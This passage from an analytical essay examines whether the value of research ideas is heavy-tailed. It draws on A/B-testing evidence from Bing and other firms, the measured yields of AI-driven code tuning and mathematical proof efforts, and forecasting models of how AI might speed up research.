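The Bing researchers tried to deal with these faults by excluding any test that showed signs of a problem, such as unexpected numbers of users in the two groups. They also excluded tests that had fewer than a million users or that ran for less than a week or more than four weeks. Long tests often involve ideas that engineers already consider promising, so the four-week limit may have removed some of the best ideas.

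A stricter approach is to delete results that look too good. Analytics Toolkit's *What Can Be Learned From 1,001 A/B Tests?* excluded 22 tests with estimated improvements of more than 100% because they probably did not come from real data. This is sensible for tests submitted by unknown users, but it necessarily thins the remaining tail. Real successes can also look like errors. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12% and set off an alert that usually indicates a software fault. The change was the best revenue-raising idea in Bing's history, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

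Pooling many minor adjustments with a few major redesigns can also create a false heavy tail, as pooling early and late records did in the speedrun. The researchers therefore studied only areas of Bing where engineers thought all ideas had similar prospects, though they could not completely rule out a mixture.

### Evidence from other companies

The 2019 overview cites studies that found heavy-tailed effects at Facebook and eBay. The eBay study fitted a Student t-distribution to tests from 2016, and the researchers used the same family of curves for Bing. Because the pattern appears at three companies, it is less likely to result from a peculiarity of Bing's software, though all three run large, established websites.

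Netflix's researchers have often used normal distributions instead. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) shows normal curves, all centred near zero, fitted to the effects in three of the company's testing programmes. These fits do not contradict the findings from Bing, because a normal curve has thin tails whatever data it is fitted to. But they show that companies with plenty of data still assume different distributions.

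The technical publisher O'Reilly lists published success rates that vary widely between companies. At Microsoft, about a third of ideas helped, a third did nothing and a third did harm. Netflix considered 90% of its ideas wrong, Booking.com said nine in ten failed to improve its indicators, and Google reported that as many as 96.1% of its ideas failed to produce positive results. Kohavi puts the success rate at Bing at 10% to 20%, well below Microsoft's average. The companies do not all define success the same way, so these figures are not a ranking. A success rate is also little guide to the tail, because it counts a tiny improvement the same as a huge one.

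### From web pages to research

Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their results to newer products or to unrelated fields such as anti-poverty programmes. Research differs from Bing's website in several ways that affect whether many small tests would work.

Bing can test each change on its existing users in a week or two and keep every change that helps. A scientist may need months to prepare a test, and a field may be able to use only one of several competing methods. The Bing model also treats ideas as independent draws, but in research one result often suggests what to try next. A test designed only to detect enormous effects would miss much of that information.

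A small test of a web page also differs from a small-scale experiment in science. Testing on fewer users makes the result noisier, but it still measures the effect the company cares about on the same kind of user. But tests on small AI models can miss methods that work only at a large scale, and repeating the tests does not fix this.

Companies that judge ideas by short-run indicators instead of long-run ones face the same problem as drug developers whose tests have low predictive validity. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) studied this with simulations and 15 Netflix experiments, in which clicks were easier to measure than plays but less valuable. In the simulations, the chance that the easier indicator would identify a good idea depended mainly on how closely it tracked the long-run goal, and hardly at all on the number of users. Combining the two indicators worked better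 than using either alone, including when the effects followed a heavy-tailed t-distribution with an alpha of 3.

The Bing results are therefore most relevant to research, such as tuning code for speed, where tests are cheap and directly measure the goal, and where many improvements can be combined. They are much less relevant to a field that can afford only a few large experiments.

### The number, quality and spread of AI-generated ideas

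The Bing calculations assume that additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. Comparing the average quality of human and AI ideas is not enough to determine whether AI can supply such ideas.

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organisations want a few great ideas, not a high average. In their model, the quality of the best ideas a group identifies depends on how many ideas it has, their average quality, how much their quality varies and how well the group can recognise the good ones. They tested this by asking students to think of new products. Some groups worked together throughout, while in others the students worked alone before meeting. The groups whose members started alone produced more and better ideas, and were better at judging them. Building on one another's suggestions, which brainstorming guides often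 recommend, did not help.

A simple example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose people's ideas average 5 on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, while an AI system's ideas average 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. If quality is normally distributed, the expected scores of the best ideas are:

| Number of ideas from each source | Best human idea | Best AI idea |
|---|---|---|
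| 10 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The AI system's ideas are better on average at every sample size, but people's best idea is better than the system's once each source has produced 100. The system could make up for this by producing more ideas, since its best of about 300 would match people's best of 100, but repeats of earlier ideas would not help.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, measured both the quality and the repetition of research ideas. They asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write project proposals and generated others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a similar style, and 79 expert reviewers scored them without knowing which ones were AI-generated. The AI proposals averaged 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, and the human ones 4.8.

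This result is about averages, and the people had not submitted their best work. Most thought of an idea specifically for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct. If value followed a Pareto distribution with alpha 2, the best of 200 ideas would be worth less than a quarter as much as the best of 4,000.

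Proposals can also sound better than they turn out to be. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned human and AI proposals to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. Reviewers again did not know which ideas came from AI. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

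The follow-up is better evidence about the value of ideas because it tested whether they worked. But it still compared averages, and 43 projects are far too few to show which source more often produces one-in-a-thousand ideas. The proposals also came from a model that has since been surpassed many times, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform. The change in ranking is a more lasting reason for caution, because any comparison that stops at written proposals could be misleading in the same way.

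### Picking winners in advance

An AI system that produces thousands of ideas is more useful if it, or anyone else, can tell which are worth testing. People can find this hard. In some areas of Bing, human raters assess changes before any A/B test, and about 20% of changes fail this assessment. A preliminary analysis by Azevedo and colleagues found that the ratings had little power to predict A/B test results, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as the rest. According to Kohavi, however, features that statistically sophisticated competitors have tested and kept are more likely to succeed than a company's own new ideas, though copying them can only help it catch up.

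Language models initially did no better at judging research proposals. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, human reviewers agreed 56% of the time on which proposals were among the best and which were among the worst, and the best AI judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time. Chance would give 50%. Because the reviewers disagreed so much, this test could show little about whether the AI's judgement was good.

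Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results as the standard instead. They gave an AI system pairs of research ideas and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a tool that searched for related papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 pairs from papers published after the original model's training data ended. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, no better than chance. General-purpose models without this training also did no better than chance.

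The system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had generated. Its accuracy would probably be closer to this in an automated laboratory, where nobody has selected the ideas for publication. If predictions and the logarithm of value were both normally distributed, this accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.41 between them. With lognormal values and a sigma of 1, a laboratory that could test only a tenth of its ideas would get 1.9 times as much total value by following the predictions as by choosing at random. That is about half of what it would get with perfect predictions.

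Accuracy at comparing pairs of ideas may not carry over to finding the best idea, because it gives every pair equal weight. A judge who ranks 999 ordinary ideas perfectly but puts the one outstanding idea last still orders 99.8% of all possible pairs correctly. If the tail is as heavy as the one at Bing, the laboratory could miss most of the value it was looking for because of that single mistake.

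## What automated research has yielded so far

The *yield* of automated research is the share of attempts that produce a real improvement. Calculating it requires a record of the failures, but companies usually announce only their successes. A few projects in 2026 recorded both, mostly in tuning code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the result.

### Tuning code

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a program in which a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for about five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and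 found 20 improvements, a yield of 2.9%.

Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. Its training time fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. On a logarithmic scale, each change contributed about 0.6% on average, less than half the average for later records in the nanoGPT speedrun.

Testing the changes on the larger model was an important check, because a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some lucky results, as A/B testing does. Cunningham and Shetty list a changed random seed among the edits that worked, which is hard to count as a better method. The other edits they list adjusted existing settings or added a simple multiplier. Karpathy said the work was not yet novel or ground-breaking, but that the improvements were real and he had missed them when tuning the code by hand.

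Other uses of the same loop had very different yields. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, reports 29 improvements in 276 experiments, or 10.5%, from a run that was still going. If this was an early stage of the two-day run, the agent found most of its improvements early, and some of the 29 did not last. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant to speed up code that parses text, and the software developer Willison counted 93 saved changes from about 120 experiments, or 78%. Karpathy had already tuned his training code, which may explain why his agent succeeded so much less often.

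Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods that try out model designs and settings automatically. Those methods mostly choose changes at random or by imitating evolution. Karpathy's agent can read research papers and learn from its earlier experiments, so the changes it tries should be better than random ones. The 2.9% yield doesn't show how much better, because nobody has reported the yield of random changes to the same code.

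Agents can make many attempts without producing many new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect recorded about 10,000 runs by agents on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that fixes the model and the data. The agents were very good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ones and needed new human records to keep improving. A single agent could spend hours on the same few settings, so in the search model the runs count as far fewer than 10,000 independent draws.

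Google's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to write and improve programs by a process modelled on evolution. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. Neither figure comes with a count of attempts, so the yield per attempt can't be calculated.

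Recovering 0.7% of all the computing power of a company as large as Google is worth a great deal, and may well be worth more than speeding up one piece of code by 23%. If that code takes up 5% of training time, the speedup saves less than 1% of the total.

The size of a gain also depends on how efficient the original code was. In AlgoTune, a test of how well AI systems speed up programs, one of the largest speedups, 142-fold, came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard numerical library. A few gains this large would make the distribution of speedups look heavy-tailed, but they mostly reflect how inefficient the original programs were.

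### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total at 1,217, of which 652 were still unsolved as of September.

AI systems have solved many of the easier problems. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped solve fifty-odd problems, with about 600 to go. He compared AI systems to machines that can jump two metres high, higher than any person. In a mountain range, they reach the tops of the lowest walls but rarely make partial progress that others could build on. Human research is usually different, because a failed attempt at a proof often produces something useful. Tao's description of AI is closer to the simplest search model, in which each draw either succeeds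 or adds nothing.

Bloom agrees that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Important exceptions included the *unit distance conjecture*, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Bloom roughly estimated that by August AI had solved three to five Erdős problems as difficult and interesting as the best of those still unsolved.

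In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) measured how often AI models resolve conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. Bloom chose 68 such conjectures in advance. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

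A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, a yield of 2.9%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. With so few successes, Astra's true yield on problems like these could plausibly be from 0.4% to 10%.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five conjectures in total. Its chance of success varied widely between conjectures. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five it resolved, but failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others that it tried at least twice each. If the chance had been the same for every attempt, the 14 successes would have covered about 13 different conjectures instead of five.

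Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a new idea. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, so most of those attempts added little. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that 12 solutions to three of the conjectures contained only seven distinct arguments.

Additional successes also cost more. The benchmark run cost roughly $10,000 per resolution, while the further attempts cost more than $60,000 for each of the three new resolutions. Some of that money was spent solving the first two again, so the comparison exaggerates how fast returns fell.

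Requiring a proof in Lean lowers the yield compared with accepting ordinary proofs. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive an advanced result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model might find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before formalising it.

The yield also went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved a combined 17 of the 68 problems (25%) by October 29. Many of those solutions came from a newer OpenAI model. This fits Tao's prediction that each big advance in the models would put a few more problems within reach. Cunningham and Shetty base a model of AI research on the same idea. A forecaster who assumed in September that Astra's yield would hold, and scaled up only the number of attempts,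 would have missed most of the progress of the next two months.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, which *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls a selection. The company said each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged some failures, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. At a yield of 2.9%, ten successes would take about 340 attempts. Assuming failures cost as much as successes, the total would be up to $680,000, compared with up to $20,000 if every attempt succeeded.

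On October 6, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model answered about 9.3% of them.

That figure could be too low or too high. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other, less interesting problems. But some of the published results may be wrong or already known, or may solve a different problem from the original one.

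Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These numbers don't establish an error rate, because mathematicians had barely begun to check the other manuscripts.

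OpenAI had formalised 300 of the main results in Lean, equal to about 42% of the remaining 719 manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Formalisation makes a logical error in those proofs very unlikely. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem and decide whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the August results.

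People also need to check whether results are new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, and it later corrected that description. In October 2025, a senior OpenAI executive had claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

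The early reactions to the October manuscripts are better evidence of their number than of their importance. Signal Desk reports that more than three dozen mathematicians described the release with words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the release answered hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse the proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

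Bloom's list is a small independent measure of importance, because he chose the problems before the release. Excluding the five Astra had already solved, others had solved 12 of the 68 by the end of October, many of them through this release. By Bloom's standard, each solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. At least some of the output is therefore important, though this evidence covers only a few of the 372 families, in fields that Erdős liked.

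The value of the release may depend mainly on a few results. The release includes claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. If the value of results follows a Pareto distribution with alpha 1.5, the best four of the 372 families account for about a fifth of the total value. Checking a hundred randomly chosen manuscripts would probably miss most of these four, even if it measured the error rate accurately.

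OpenAI said that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The most valuable results may have taken more, since two of the most prominent, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure.

### Research without a fixed question

Tuning code and proving a conjecture both start from a question that somebody else has chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that it is often much harder.

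Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a yield, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. But the result fits OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, in which its researchers credited the central ideas to people.

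### Scientists who use AI

Research by people using AI has a much longer record. Hao and colleagues (2026) compared scientists who use AI with those who don't, in more than 40 million natural science papers from four decades. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that the scientists in this study who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. People still chose the questions, and "AI" here includes older machine learning methods, since most of the period came before today's language models.

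The finding about quantity may mostly reflect who uses AI. Suppose half of all scientists work in well-funded laboratories and publish six papers each, while the rest publish two. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second use AI, and AI has no effect on anyone's output, users still publish 1.7 times as many papers as non-users. Differences in age, field and ambition could widen the gap. Comparing the same scientists before and after they start using AI would remove only some of this bias, because people may adopt a new tool just as they begin a promising project.

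Paper counts also can't show whether AI helps produce the best papers. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a study summary by a co-author's research group, reports that papers using AI receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers and appear nearly 20% more often in the top quarter of journals. Both results are encouraging, but top-quarter journals publish many ordinary papers, and a few very highly cited papers can double an average.

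Scientists who use AI receive nearly five times as many citations as other scientists, and about 1.6 times as many per paper. They also write more papers, so their most-cited papers would have more citations even if citations per paper were equal. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists, the most-cited paper of someone who writes 30 papers typically has about 1.6 times as many citations as that of someone who writes ten, through luck alone.

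The Chicago summary reports that less than a quarter of the papers in AI research receive 80% of the citations, and treats this as a sign of concentration. The figure is not unusual on its own, since on the common citation curve the top 38% of cited papers receive 80% of citations. If nearly half of all papers have no citations, as in Redner's data from 1981, those top papers make up about 20% of all papers. Showing that AI makes citations more unequal would require comparing papers from the same fields and years that do and don't use it.

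Three times as many papers may not make up for a 4.63% narrower range of topics if the best ideas lie in the missing topics. The Chicago group argues that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data and away from foundational questions, where data are scarce. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite research on drug discovery in which AI helped most with drugs of medium novelty, which would improve the middle of the distribution more than its tail.

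AI can also widen the range of topics researchers study. Hill and Stein (2026) found that after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structures were already available. AlphaFold 2 supplied the missing data, while most AI tools depend on existing data. Whether AI narrows a field may therefore depend on whether it supplies missing data or relies on what already exists.

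### Why the yields are hard to compare

The table gives the yields for which both attempts and successes are known. It also includes two other tests that Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements that one public collection then had in Lean. In the second round of the First Proof project, four AI systems tried ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published.

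| Record | Attempted | Succeeded | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch on training code | 700 changes | 20 | 2.9% |
| Autoresearch on text-parsing code | 120 changes | 93 | 78% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's list, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's list, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's October release | 4,000 problems | 372 families | 9.3% |
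| First Proof, second round | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Much of this variation comes from the choice of problem, and a laboratory can always raise its success rate by choosing easier ones. Every First Proof problem had a known, short proof, while Bloom picked the hardest and most interesting open questions he could find. The two sets would give the same value per attempt if a success on Bloom's list were worth about 24 times as much as one in First Proof, which seems quite possible.

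The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For the text-parsing code, each of the 93 saved changes counts as a success, however small.

Unreported failures can distort even records that look complete. Suppose 20 people each run 100 experiments with a true yield of 3%, and only the luckiest announces the result. That person will typically report a yield of 6% or 7%, even after accurately counting all 100 attempts. Bloom's list avoids this problem because the researchers published it with the results for every model on every conjecture.

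None of these records is large enough to show whether AI produces the rarest and most valuable ideas. If the value of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with alpha 2, one idea in 10,000 is worth at least 50 times the average. An AI system would then have a 7% chance of finding one in 700 attempts, a 33% chance in 4,000, and a 95% chance in about 30,000. The absence of a huge success from Karpathy's two-day run is therefore almost no evidence that his agent couldn't produce one.

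A large success may also take years to recognise, because neither small-scale tests nor early citations identify it reliably. Mathematicians expect to need years to understand the October manuscripts.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that recognition can be much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. The disproof used existing tools in a way nobody had tried. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had missed this approach because they believed the conjecture. She thinks the experts who gathered to study the answer would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a case like this, since experts rarely overlook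 such an approach to a major problem.

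## How forecasting models treat the tail

The yields of automated research vary too much between tasks for forecasters to use a single figure, so they have to assume how many ideas AI will produce and how good those ideas will be. The tail determines how much a drop in quality matters, and even models without an explicit tail can contain an assumption about it.

### Ten times as many ideas at half the quality

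Suppose people in a field test 1,000 ideas and AI adds another 10,000. Each AI idea is a draw from the human distribution with its value cut in half, and the field uses only its best idea. With a Pareto tail, the calculation has four steps:

1. An AI idea is worth more than x only if the draw behind it, before the cut, was worth more than 2x.
2. The chance of that is (m/2x)^alpha, which is 2^(−alpha) times the chance that a human idea is worth more than x.
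3. At alpha 2, an AI idea is therefore a quarter as likely as a human one to beat any high value. The 10,000 AI ideas are worth 2,500 human draws, or 2.5 times what people produce.
4. The field has the equivalent of 3.5 times as many draws as before, so its best idea becomes √3.5, or about 1.9, times as good.

With an exponential tail, the chance that an AI idea beats x is e^(−2sx), the square of the chance for a human idea. The best of 1,000 human ideas is typically at a level that one in 1,000 human ideas exceeds, but only one in a million AI ideas does. The 10,000 AI ideas contain on average 0.01 ideas that good, while another 1,000 human ideas would contain one. Adding the AI ideas therefore has about the same effect as adding 1% more human ideas, and it improves the best idea by about 0.1%.

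| Distribution of idea value | Worth of the AI ideas, as a multiple of the human draws | Rise in the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, alpha 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 times |
| Pareto, alpha 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 times |
| Pareto, alpha 3 | 1.25 | 1.3 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 0.77 | 1.2 times |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 1.001 times |

Lower quality matters less under a heavy tail, because the best ideas are so far above the rest that an idea half as good is still outstanding, whereas under a thin tail it would be ordinary. This difference between the tails grows as a field matures. With a million human ideas and ten million AI ideas half as good, the AI ideas are still worth 2.5 times the human ones under a Pareto distribution with alpha 2, but only 0.26 times under the lognormal and 0.00001 times under the exponential.

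"Half the quality" could also mean that AI has good ideas half as often, but that they are just as valuable. Ten times as many ideas are then equivalent to five times as many human draws under any distribution. The best idea becomes 2.4 times as good at alpha 2 and 1.26 times as good under the exponential, a far smaller difference between tails. A forecaster who applies a quality discount has to decide whether it lowers the frequency of good ideas or their value, because a measured yield shows only how often ideas succeed.

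If the values of ideas add up, ten times as many ideas at half the value raise the expected total sixfold, whatever the tail.

### A ceiling on what AI can find

In the calculation so far, AI can find ideas of any value, given enough draws. Suppose instead that its ideas are capped at the level that one human idea in 1,000 exceeds. After 1,000 human draws, there is a 63% chance that people have already beaten that level, in which case AI can't improve on the best idea.

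In the other 37% of cases, AI can raise the best idea only as far as the ceiling. At alpha 2, the ceiling is √ε times the best human idea, where ε is the exponential variable from Jones's theorem. The average of √ε, with values below 1 counted as 1, is 1.14. AI therefore improves the best idea by at most 14% on average, whether it produces 10,000 ideas or 10 billion.

The same ceiling has little effect when the values of ideas are summed. At alpha 2, AI ideas above the ceiling would have held only 1.6% of the value of all AI ideas without it, so the total rises 5.9-fold instead of sixfold. A forecaster can therefore consistently predict both that AI will help greatly with the many small improvements to a product and that it will rarely improve on the best idea in a field.

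### A limit on testing

Suppose there is no ceiling, but the field can still test only 1,000 of its 11,000 ideas. If it chose at random, it would test about 91 human ideas and 909 AI ones. At alpha 2, these 1,000 ideas together would be equivalent to 318 human draws, and the best idea would be 44% worse than if the field had ignored AI.

A screening test that needs few resources can change this. Suppose the screen rejects ten of every eleven ideas but passes an outstanding idea with probability h. The 1,000 ideas that pass are then worth 3,500h human draws, so the screen has to keep at least 29% of outstanding ideas for AI to help. If it keeps half, the best idea is 1.3 times as good as with human ideas alone. Under an exponential tail, the whole pool is worth only 1,010 human draws, and the screen would have to keep 99% of outstanding ideas to break even.

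Keeping half of one-in-a-thousand ideas seems feasible in some fields. The AI system that picked the better of two unpublished research ideas 63.6% of the time would keep roughly that share if its predictions and the logarithm of value were normally distributed, and if its accuracy on ordinary pairs carried over to outstanding ideas.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty built a simple model around the idea of a ceiling. It treats possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but AI agents can reach only a fraction, λ. Agents are cheaper, so they are faster at finding the apples they can reach.

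If spending finds each remaining apple at a rate r, the chance that an apple is still on the tree after spending x is e^(−rx). A low apple has to escape both people and agents, while a high one has to escape only people. The share of apples left is therefore

λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

where H stands for humans and A for agents.

Suppose that agents can reach half of the apples, and that the rates per million dollars are 0.1 for people and 1 for agents. People have already spent $10 million, which leaves 36.8% of the apples. It then pays to use agents until another dollar spent on them finds no more than another dollar spent on people. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on agents reaches

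(1/r_A) · ln(λ(r_A − r_H)/((1 − λ)r_H))

which is $2.2 million here. The table shows the result, along with two ways the company could continue from there.

| Spending | Apples left afterwards | Human spending with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| $2.2 million on agents | 20.4% | $5.9 million |
| Then another $2.2 million on the same agents | 18.6% | $0.9 million |
| Or $2.4 million on a stronger model that reaches three-quarters of the apples | 10.2% | $6.9 million |

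The first round of spending on agents produces many discoveries for the money, but repeating it with the same model isn't worth the cost. A stronger model brings another jump in progress. Between jumps, people progress at their old rate, making about a tenth of the remaining discoveries with each million dollars. A forecaster who extrapolated from the rate of progress just after a model's release would greatly overestimate future progress.

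Most other models of AI research assume that AI either makes people more productive or replaces them one for one, and both assumptions produce a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect one-time jumps, though they think overall progress may still look smooth, because companies release new models often and each human discovery gives agents more to improve. They leave out the help that agents give to people and the possibility that searchers learn where to look.

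Agents can still cause lasting acceleration in a second version of the model, where the apples they pick help build taller agents. Suppose each extra unit of height exposes f apples, and each apple adds β units to the next generation's height. If fβ is 1.2, each generation's height gain is 20% larger than the last. If fβ is 0.8, the gains shrink, and their total approaches five times the first gain. The result depends on how densely apples grow just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured.

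The model ranks ideas by how difficult they are for an agent but doesn't assign them values, so it has no heavy tail. If more valuable ideas were always more difficult and value followed a Pareto distribution, agents that could reach all but the top 1% of ideas would capture 90% of the total value at alpha 2, but only 34% at alpha 1.1. However, the nanoGPT speedrun showed that difficult ideas aren't always the valuable ones.

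In their introduction, Cunningham and Shetty value the improvements agents could find in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour. In a later passage they put the figure at around a month, which they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence. The week is closer to an estimate they quote from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that an AI made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress on one task. A forecast that used the month instead of the week would make each jump about four times as large.

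According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR later measured agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Interviews with two speedrun contributors and estimates by a language model suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% speed-up. METR then let six models work alone on the speedrun's March 2026 code, with up to $10,000 each. Their horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for about 22 hours of human work.

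The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by only about 1% and 1.5%, and even the best result is worth less than a week of labour. These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier figures, because under the apple-picking model, agents will find fewer improvements in code that people and other agents have already improved. Companies have since released stronger models.

### Research taste as a number

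Other forecasts treat the quality of ideas as a skill that AI can acquire. The AI Futures Model simulates how companies might automate AI research. It calculates research effort by multiplying the number of experiments, adjusted for diminishing returns, by the research taste of whoever chooses them. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7.

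The model assumes that taste is lognormal, with the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times the median. The 99.9th percentile of a normal distribution is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so sigma is ln 3.7 divided by 3.09, or about 0.42. At that sigma, the top 1% of researchers account for only 2.9% of the total taste.

This is much smaller than the inequality in citations. On the common citation curve, where sigma is 1.14, the 99.9th-percentile paper has 34 times as many citations as the median one. But much of that spread is luck specific to single papers, so the personal factor Q in the study of physicists' careers is a fairer comparison. Its sigma is 0.46, which puts the 99.9th-percentile physicist at 4.1 times the median. The two estimates are surprisingly close, though Q may include reputation and funding as well as taste.

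The modellers take their evidence on human research taste from a survey of 12 people, which they advise treating with great caution. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an informal argument, guesses that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile. With a sigma of 0.42, a one-in-a-thousand researcher has only 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th percentile, and a one-in-a-million researcher has 4.3 times.

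The sigma matters most when the model extrapolates beyond the human range. In the model, AI's taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations each time *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows by a given factor. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53, so an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have 45 times the median taste. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that far out, so no data on people can confirm the figure.

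The extrapolation assumes that the pattern among people continues beyond the human range, and that extra computing power keeps improving taste at the same rate. Past experiments may also not contain enough information for anyone to choose new ones 45 times as well. The model includes an upper limit on taste, which slows the growth, but the modelers have to choose that limit too.

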